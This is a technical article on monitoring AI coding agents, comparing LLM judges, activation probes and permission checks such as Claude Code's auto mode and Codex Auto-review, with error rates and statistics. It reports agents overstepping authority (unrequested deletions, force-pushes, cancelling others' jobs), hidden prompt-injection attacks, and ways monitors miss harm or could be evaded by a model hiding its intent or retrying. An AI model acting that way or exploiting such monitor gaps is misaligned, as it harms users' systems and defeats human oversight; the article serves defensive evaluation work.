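The operator of a language-model judge writes its instructions in ordinary language, without having to define a secret or a risky action exactly. Software adds the action and whatever context the judge should see. The judge returns a verdict or score, sometimes after reasoning about the case, and the software turns that answer into a decision. Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's check on Codex both work this way. When a user makes a vague request, such as to clean up old branches, a judge can consider what the user probably meant, which a fixed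 rule cannot do.

OpenAI uses a judge to review code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that can search the whole codebase and run programs. In October 2025 it handled over 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

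These percentages roughly indicate precision, since programmers presumably act on comments they find correct and important. They do not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues did test recall, but only on bugs that people had already found. They also chose to accept somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. That may suit a tool that advises a programmer, but an operator guarding a live database might prefer to accept more false alarms and miss fewer problems.

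Results from other tasks show how much a judge's errors depend on the question. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compared a judge with human verdicts on 292 attempts to combine conflicting edits to a program. The judge accepted none of the bad attempts and only 64.6% of the good ones. If bad attempts are treated as harmful actions, it had no false negatives and a false-positive rate of about 35%. In a separate blind sample of 20 cases, a version of the judge accepted two of the four bad attempts. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it casts doubt on the absence of false negatives in the larger comparison. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that models judging whether a task had succeeded were similarly cautious, with precision of 77–89% and recall of 35–65%.

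Judges also have biases that a fixed rule lacks. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the order of the options can influence a judge and that judges tend to favour text from their own model. In its experiment, two judges from different vendors assessed each text without being told which model wrote it, and people settled disagreements.

### Probes on internal activations

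*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that read a model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has used the findings to put probes into live versions of Gemini.

For a prompt of *n* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, let **x**ⱼ be the list of activations at token *j* in one layer of the model. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and averages over the prompt:

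*s* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ **w** · **x**ⱼ

It then adds a learned constant *b* and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + *b*))

The probe flags the prompt if *q* exceeds a threshold *τ*. If *s* is 1.5 and *b* is −1, then *q* is about 0.62, so the probe flags the prompt at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

To train the probe, engineers collect prompts labelled *y* = 1 if harmful and *y* = 0 if acceptable. They run these through the model, save the activations, and adjust **w** and *b* to reduce the average of −*y* log *q* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*), which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. They then choose *τ* using different prompts. Kramár and colleagues weighted the error rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

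The table compares a judge, the simple probe above, and the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older-generation model.

| Test prompts | Error | Judge | Simple probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | Wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
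| Ordinary very long prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks developed over several turns | Missed | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Automatically disguised attacks | Missed | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The simple probe missed almost every attack in a very long prompt because it averages over all the tokens, and a short harmful request barely changes an average over several hundred thousand. The selected probe calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere cannot lower the score. This probe was still weak when the harm emerged over several turns. The ordinary short prompts mixed samples of real traffic with data used to train Gemini, experts selected and labelled the short attacks, and the long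 and multi-turn prompts were synthetic. Error rates in live use may therefore differ. The study covers only prompts about cyberattacks, and a probe on an agent's tool calls would need its own training and tests.

A probe can run while the model is still generating a response. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that lets a probe either stop the response before the next token or run alongside the model without delaying it.

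A monitor can perform well on average across thresholds but poorly at the one an operator uses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor that used both activations and visible features to detect high-stakes prompts. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64% of high-stakes prompts at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Each case combined ten attempts at the same task, so this result does not measure performance on a single run.

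False alarms also accumulate over a session. If each of *n* independent checks wrongly flags an acceptable action with probability *f*, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Checks on the same session are rarely independent, so the actual chance may be lower. An operator who sets a limit on false alarms should state whether it applies to each action or to the whole task.

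### Detecting drift in totals

Totals can show a change that no single verdict reveals. The operator picks a quantity, such as the share of actions a monitor flags, measures it over a reference period, and then tests whether recent values differ by more than chance would explain. For example, a monitor that normally flags 2.4% of actions should flag about 240 in a month with 10,000 actions, with a standard deviation of about 15 if the actions are independent. A month with 300 flags would be about four standard deviations above normal and worth investigating. Actions within a session usually resemble each other, so real totals vary more than this and need a wider margin.

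Such a test can't identify the cause. The extra flags could come from more harmful actions, a new group of customers or a change in the monitor. The test is also poor at detecting increases in rare harm. If harmful actions doubled from 5 to 10 in 10,000, a monitor with 80% recall would flag only four more actions per 10,000, far too few to stand out.

A monitor's false-positive rate can drift when the model it monitors is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on public models, set the probes' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then updated the models without changing the probes. In 10 of the 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. A check based on AUROC would have missed the problem, because AUROC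 changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores had moved relative to the threshold.

Shire and Kim also tested ways to detect this without new labels. One method rescored stored harmless prompts and estimated the new false-positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores. It identified 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, caught more of those cases but cleared only 54.3% of the others, because it also reacted to score changes that had little effect at the threshold. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase.

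Runtime verification does not easily replace these tests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that basic temporal logic lacks the arithmetic needed to express a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) makes the broader point that standard temporal logic gives yes-or-no answers, while the safety of a partly random agent is a matter of probability. A violation shows that a property failed in one run, but an operator needs many runs to estimate how often it fails.

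### How much written reasoning reveals

A judge can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act, which could expose a harmful plan before the first harmful action. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use this reasoning to tell that a model is taking dangerous actions. Researchers distinguish this from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A model could also write a safe plan and then do something else, so checking whether its actions match its plan requires a separate test.

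A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor without being completely faithful. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a monitor needs to see the reasoning required for dangerous actions, and that hidden reasoning on harmless tasks does not matter. The argument is persuasive for harm so complicated that a model must work through it in text. But monitoring the reasoning offers little protection against a single careless deletion, which may need no written reasoning. It also fails if the model reasons internally or writes in a form the monitor cannot understand.

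The experiments by Heidari and colleagues show a related gap. The models' activations often distinguished tests from ordinary prompts, but their outputs rarely did. Recognising a test is not a harmful action, and a classifier's success does not prove that the information affected the model's behaviour. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model has not registered something just because its output does not mention it.

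*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report on five conditions for monitoring a model's reasoning, including whether reading the reasoning catches more than watching actions alone. That comparison matters because reasoning can also mislead a monitor, which is why Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its monitor's input. An operator could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the reasoning, so that a persuasive explanation cannot override an alarm about the action.

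### Blind spots and the monitors that suit them

The matches below are inferences from how each method works. None of them removes the blind spot completely.

| Blind spot | Most suitable monitor | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No detector exists for the harm | A judge with broad instructions, or rules that block unlisted actions | The judge may not recognise the harm; the rules may block useful work |
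| Each step looks acceptable | Runtime verification, or a judge that sees the whole session | The record may lack the earlier event that matters |
| Several agents share the behaviour | Rules or runtime verification over their combined records | One agent's records may belong to another company |
| Harm appears weeks later | Totals, combined with later reports of outcomes | The result comes too late to stop the action |
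| People dispute what counts as harm | Fixed rules for agreed limits, and people for the rest | The rules may settle the wrong question |
| Written reasoning omits the cause | Monitoring of actions, with probes as a second source | A probe may detect something that did not cause the action |

Monitors often lack a detector for the harmful action, even on benchmarks designed around known attacks. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 483 attacks from STAC, a collection of harmful sequences built from steps that look harmless, and 136 ended in an action outside their five categories, such as a change to a spam filter. On another collection, R-Judge, the properties barely separated unsafe records from safe ones, flagging 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved harmful content, such as private information or dangerous advice, which can't be detected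 from the order of tool calls.

With several agents, the problem can come from how their permissions combine. One agent may be allowed to read customer records and post summaries to a shared folder, while another may read the folder and email outsiders. Each stays within its own permissions, but together they can send customer data out of the firm. MiniScope covers only single agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations before deployment to find where live checks are needed. Shi and colleagues applied one Progent policy to a coordinator and six specialist agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded before. A shared policy was possible because all seven agents worked for the same user.

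Delayed harm is difficult for every family of monitors to catch because the evidence does not yet exist when the monitor has to decide. If an agent switches off a backup that nobody needs until a disk fails a month later, a rule can block the change only if someone anticipated it. Without such a rule, the operator can still link the loss to the logged change and use that change as a labelled example for future monitors.

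Disagreement about the correct answer affects how every monitor is measured. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* cites a comparison in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 85% of cases without a tie, while the humans agreed with each other in 81%. A monitor's apparent mistake may therefore be a reasonable difference of opinion. In one benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people labelled 15 of the 54 groups of cases, and a model calibrated to human scores labelled the other 39. If a judge makes the same mistake as the labelling model, the benchmark counts that mistake as a correct answer.

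### When a second monitor helps

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions, and the operator blocks anything that either flags. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second adds nothing and the combined rate stays at 20%. For two monitors with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation *ρ* between their misses, the combined rate is

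*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20% and *ρ* at 0.5, this gives 12%. Adding a second monitor also increases false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 2% of acceptable actions and those errors are independent, together they flag almost 4%.

A cascade that blocks an action only when both monitors object removes false alarms that the two do not share, but lets through anything that either one misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade of this kind that Anthropic tested for a month on real Claude traffic. A probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic for a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so the second classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe flagged. These figures measure the burden on users, but the miss rate on live traffic is unknown.

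Kramár and colleagues used a different cascade, in which the probe classified the clear cases and passed only uncertain ones to a judge. Sending about 8% of cases to the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the judge alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide and overlapped. The judge raised more false alarms on legitimate security questions, while the probe missed more attacks spread over several turns.

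Monitors from different families are more likely to make different mistakes, but a rule and a judge will both fail if neither receives the argument that makes a call dangerous. OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator use the same underlying model, so the reviewer may overlook the kinds of error that the generator makes. Trębacz and colleagues test for this by comparing how often comments on machine-written and human-written code lead to changes, though they acknowledge that the test is indirect. A direct test would run both monitors on the same labelled harmful actions and count those that both missed. This count can't be calculated from the separate miss rates, because if two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions, the share missed by both could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

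## How well do automated checks decide whether a single action may run?

Claude Code's auto mode, the check in the branch-deletion example, is a two-stage cascade that blocks an action only when both stages flag it. Anthropic has published error rates for each stage, and outside researchers have also tested the system, so there is more evidence about it than about most checks on single actions. OpenAI's check on Codex covers a different set of actions.

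### How auto mode sorts actions

Most of what the agent does never reaches the monitor. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, each tool call falls into one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with any calls the user has approved in advance. These run at once.
- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run at once, because programmers can inspect and reverse them using version control.
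- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and handing work to a second agent. The monitor checks each of these before it runs.

A user's own settings could defeat this arrangement. Many programmers tell Claude Code to allow every command that starts with "python", which permits anything a Python script can do. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

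An operator can edit three parts of the monitor's otherwise fixed instructions: what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. By default, the monitor trusts only the repository the user is working in. More than twenty rules block actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs or searching for passwords that the user never mentioned. The monitor has to evaluate what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor evaluates the script.

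The monitor must also treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to cancel it. The monitor should block this cancellation because the job could belong to someone else.

Anthropic tried other inputs for the monitor before settling on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' results made the monitor do worse on a test set of real mistakes. The monitor missed the fewest mistakes when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

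### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Acceptable calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but raised the miss rate on both sets of harmful actions.

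The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52, too few to estimate the rate precisely. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor may be worse at catching those. The miss rate was much lower on the synthetic leaks, perhaps because invented cases are easier or because leaks are easier to recognise than other kinds of overreach.

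### Why most misses concerned consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor treated that as permission for the new one.

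A check can identify a deletion from the command itself, but users often don't state the limits of their consent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a problem of authorisation, in which the agent has to infer which actions are off-limits because users rarely list them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which removing one explicit statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. That experiment measured the agent rather than the monitor, and the similarity to Anthropic's 17% is a coincidence. But auto mode's monitor relies on the same user messages, so it loses the same information when the user leaves that statement out.

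As of March, Anthropic had found no change to the monitor's instructions that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good. By late November, Anthropic's documentation set a stricter standard for consent. A user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Writing "you can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers one action. The monitor has to guess less because it can check the text for these details. It is unclear whether the stricter standard reduced the misses, because Anthropic's August announcement gave no new result for the 52 actions.

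If a user writes "don't push", the monitor blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. The monitor finds the ban by rereading the conversation at every check, so the ban may be lost if its message disappears when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule.

### What has changed since March

Interactive sessions in terminals and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. The default monitor is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, and it also receives the project's file of standing instructions. If Anthropic's servers run the check but return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

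Other changes loosened the check. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to a repository's main branch among the actions to block, but the current rules allow it by default. The limits of three refusals in a row or twenty in a session remain, but reaching one no longer ends an unattended run. The check still blocks the action, but the agent keeps working.

The March error rates therefore describe an older model applying different rules. A later test gives some idea of the effect of the changes. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the monitor by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, including whether a repository was public, and Apollo retested it, partly on attacks withheld from Anthropic. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to the withheld attacks,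 where the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

### What outside researchers found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the original auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Its 128 prompts covered four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how directly they named the target, how many things they could refer to, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. For each prompt, fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised. The agent worked in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something.

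Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%). In 51 of those 115 cases, the agent edited a file in the project folder, which tier 2 allowed automatically, without a check by the monitor. The monitor examined the other 91 unauthorised actions and missed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it examined.

The test's construction explains part of the problem with file edits. The project files stood in for live systems, so editing a list of stored objects counted as deleting the objects, though it usually wouldn't delete them in a real cloud service. The 70.3% is harder to dismiss. In the branch-deletion tasks, the agent used only git commands, all of which went to the monitor, yet the monitor missed 17 of 22 unauthorised deletions. Anthropic used this kind of deletion as an example of what auto mode should stop.

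Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's 17%. A language model labelled the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The result is best read as a miss rate for vague requests on shared systems, where users have most reason to want a check.

A command's text may also not show what it does. The command "make clean" runs whatever a project's build file lists under that name, which might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these tasks with no check and in 62.7% with auto mode. In 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which the obvious way to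 fulfil a request causes harm, the rates were 19.7% and 14.8%.

These figures are shares of tasks that ended in harm. They aren't miss rates in the usual sense, because in some tasks the agent never attempted the harmful action. Wu and colleagues also replaced Anthropic's monitor model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and used the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. So they tested auto mode's rules and inputs, but not the combination of models that most customers use.

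The researchers were comparing auto mode with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Caper then gives the monitor a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the monitor rejects them. When Caper replaced auto mode's monitor inside Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9% of the hidden-tool tasks and 10.0% of the SABER tasks. In a separate comparison, Caper's monitor blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the hidden-tool tasks without the report of changes, and 1.0% with it. The monitor's main problem on these tasks was poor information, and making it stricter would not have helped it distinguish the harmless versions from the harmful ones.

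Caper can undo changes only inside its sandbox, so a payment or an email needs a different safeguard. Neither benchmark included a tool that detects the sandbox and acts harmlessly until it runs outside it.

### Codex Auto-review

By default, Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, where it can change files only in designated folders and has no internet access. Commands that stay within these limits run without a check, but the agent must request approval for anything outside them. Since April 2026, users have been able to let a second model, which OpenAI calls Auto-review, answer these requests.

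*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative because the proportions depend on the work and on the sandbox's settings. The snapshot measures only interruptions, not whether the 713 approvals were right.

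Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic tests to measure the reviewer's errors. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by hostile instructions when the attack involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to need blocking. On the hard version of another test, MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1%, but a session counted as caught if the reviewer rejected any action in it, even if the rejection came after the damage or concerned a harmless step.

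The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is its false-positive rate only if the users were right to approve those requests. If some users approved requests without reading them, the reviewer may have been correct to disagree.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that receives more information than Anthropic's. It gets tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. For example, it could check who owns a job before letting the agent cancel it. But hostile text in a tool result can then reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Codex interrupts the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer examines again and may still refuse.

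OpenAI states two main limits of Auto-review. It does not guarantee security, because OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. It also can't be relied on against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. OpenAI (2026) therefore combines Auto-review with other controls when its own staff use Codex. Fixed rules allow familiar harmless commands and stop some dangerous ones, a network policy blocks certain websites, and security staff can use the logs to investigate alerts.

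In July, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model would try to redefine the home folder as a temporary one and then delete the real one by mistake. For most tasks, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide, *权限*, still recommends starting in the mode that asks a person.

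Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test both products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in content the agent would read. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With all checks off, the success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

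The Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, so this test provides very little evidence about auto mode's monitor. It provides more about Auto-review, which stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and left out both companies' browser protections. Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and suggested trying a malicious software package containing instructions for the agent.

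### Approval fatigue and the 1,053 testers

Both companies built these checks partly because people who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that they review plans more carefully, though people can also reject a plan as a matter of taste. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so for many users the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check.

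To compare auto mode with people directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a special test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The published totals and the number of disagreements are enough to work out the full table:

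| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column roughly shows how much a person would add to auto mode. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers caught six, so using both would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. The testers did worse on these commands than on the ones auto mode blocked, which suggests that testers and auto mode tend to miss the same commands.

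Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but if Anthropic didn't randomise when the dangerous prompt appeared, the people who had reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance, but how far it applies outside the study is less certain. The company that sells auto mode designed the comparison. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command and knew less about what belonged in the project. A programmer looking after a live database might well catch more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make people more careful.

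The planted command was also well suited to an automated check because it was clearly dangerous and unrelated to the user's request. The monitor didn't have to judge how far someone's consent went, which is where auto mode made most of its mistakes in March. Anthropic didn't report how many acceptable commands auto mode or the testers blocked in the study, and a monitor can raise its recall by blocking more commands.

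For its second comparison, Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (comparable to deleting rows from a production database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

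These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the share of all sessions that were both flagged and harmful would be slightly lower for manual approval (0.063%) than for auto mode (0.072%). Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different experience or given the agent different work.

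The two studies have different weaknesses, but both favour auto mode. Together they make it likely that auto mode stops more of the obviously dangerous commands than a typical user clicking through prompts. They don't show that it does better than someone who knows the system and reads each command. Anthropic doesn't claim that either. In March it called replacing careful manual review with auto mode "arguably a regression", and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also advised using auto mode in isolated environments.

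### What the error rates mean when harm is rare

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that auto mode checks a million actions. At its March error rates, it would catch 83 of the 100 harmful actions. It would also block 0.4% of the 999,900 acceptable ones, or about 4,000. Its precision, the share of blocked actions that are harmful, would be 83 out of roughly 4,083, or about 2%.

The base rate is an assumption, so the table also gives the results for two higher ones:

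| Harmful share of a million actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |

The real base rate depends heavily on the work. In *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark designed to provoke overeager behaviour, agents went beyond their authority in 19.51% of tasks, even though the requests were harmless. This rate is per task, and the tasks were deliberately difficult, so it can't replace the one in 10,000 here. But it shows that a base rate from ordinary coding might be a poor guide to harder assignments.

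The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic accepted the second stage's extra misses. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the first stage alone would catch about 93 of the 100 harmful actions in a million, but it would also block 85,000 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would miss about ten more harmful actions and avoid about 81,000 of those unnecessary blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the ten would be.

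What happens after a block matters as much as the check's precision. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another way to proceed, so a false alarm causes little more than a retry. If every block went to a person, they would see about 48 false alarms for each real one, and approval fatigue would soon return.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If the monitor misses 17% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. With twenty attempts, the chance is 98%. These figures are probably too high, because a monitor that has blocked one version of a command is likely to block a close variant. They still show why a limit on refusals is useful, and why it is risky to let an unattended agent continue after reaching that limit.

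Low precision also makes the number of blocks a poor measure of an agent's conduct. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its sessions in auto mode included a refusal, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce a refusal in 10% of sessions if each contained about 26 independent checks. Anthropic's documentation also attributes repeated blocks mainly to the monitor lacking information about the user's systems. If an operator restricted an agent after a certain number of blocks without having anyone examine them, the restriction could easily be the result of the monitor's mistakes.

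## How much evidence is needed to say how often a system fails?

A count of blocked actions is mostly a count of false alarms, so an operator who wants a failure rate has to count failures that someone has confirmed. A record with no failures is the easiest to interpret. Suppose reviewers examine *n* independent actions and never overlook a failure. If the agent fails with probability *p*, the chance that they find nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* clean reviews, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

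3 / *n*

After 300 reviews with no failures, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were above 1%, the reviewers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic to work out how rare a behaviour their sample could detect. They graded about 100,000 conversations for each of several OpenAI models, and note that a behaviour with a true rate of roughly 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

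To show that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 actions, reviewers need to check about 300,000 actions and find no failures. If they catch only 83% of failures, as auto mode did for overeager actions in March, the failure rate they observe is 0.83 times the true rate, and they need about 361,000 reviews with no failures found. Finding a single failure in *n* reviews raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so even perfect reviewers would then need about 474,000 reviews in total.

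A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that fails on average once in 100,000 actions has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it could fail no more than about once in 2.8 million actions, which is 28 times better than the claim the test supports.

### What a small test leaves open

Auto mode's 83% recall comes from a test in which it missed about nine of 52 overeager actions. Wilson's interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate. Recall could therefore be between 70% and 91%, and the 361,000 reviews could be between 330,000 and 429,000. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many cases. Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires an agent to try something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

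The interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for the bias from leaving out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Even so, many evaluations provide less. In the NIST research post *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that some reports of benchmark results omit error bars.

### Correcting for the monitor's mistakes

Nobody can review hundreds of thousands of actions by hand every month, so it is tempting to let the monitor do the counting and correct for its known errors. A monitor flags a share *r* of the harmful actions and a share *f* of the acceptable ones. If *p* is the true failure rate, the share of all actions it flags is *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

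true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

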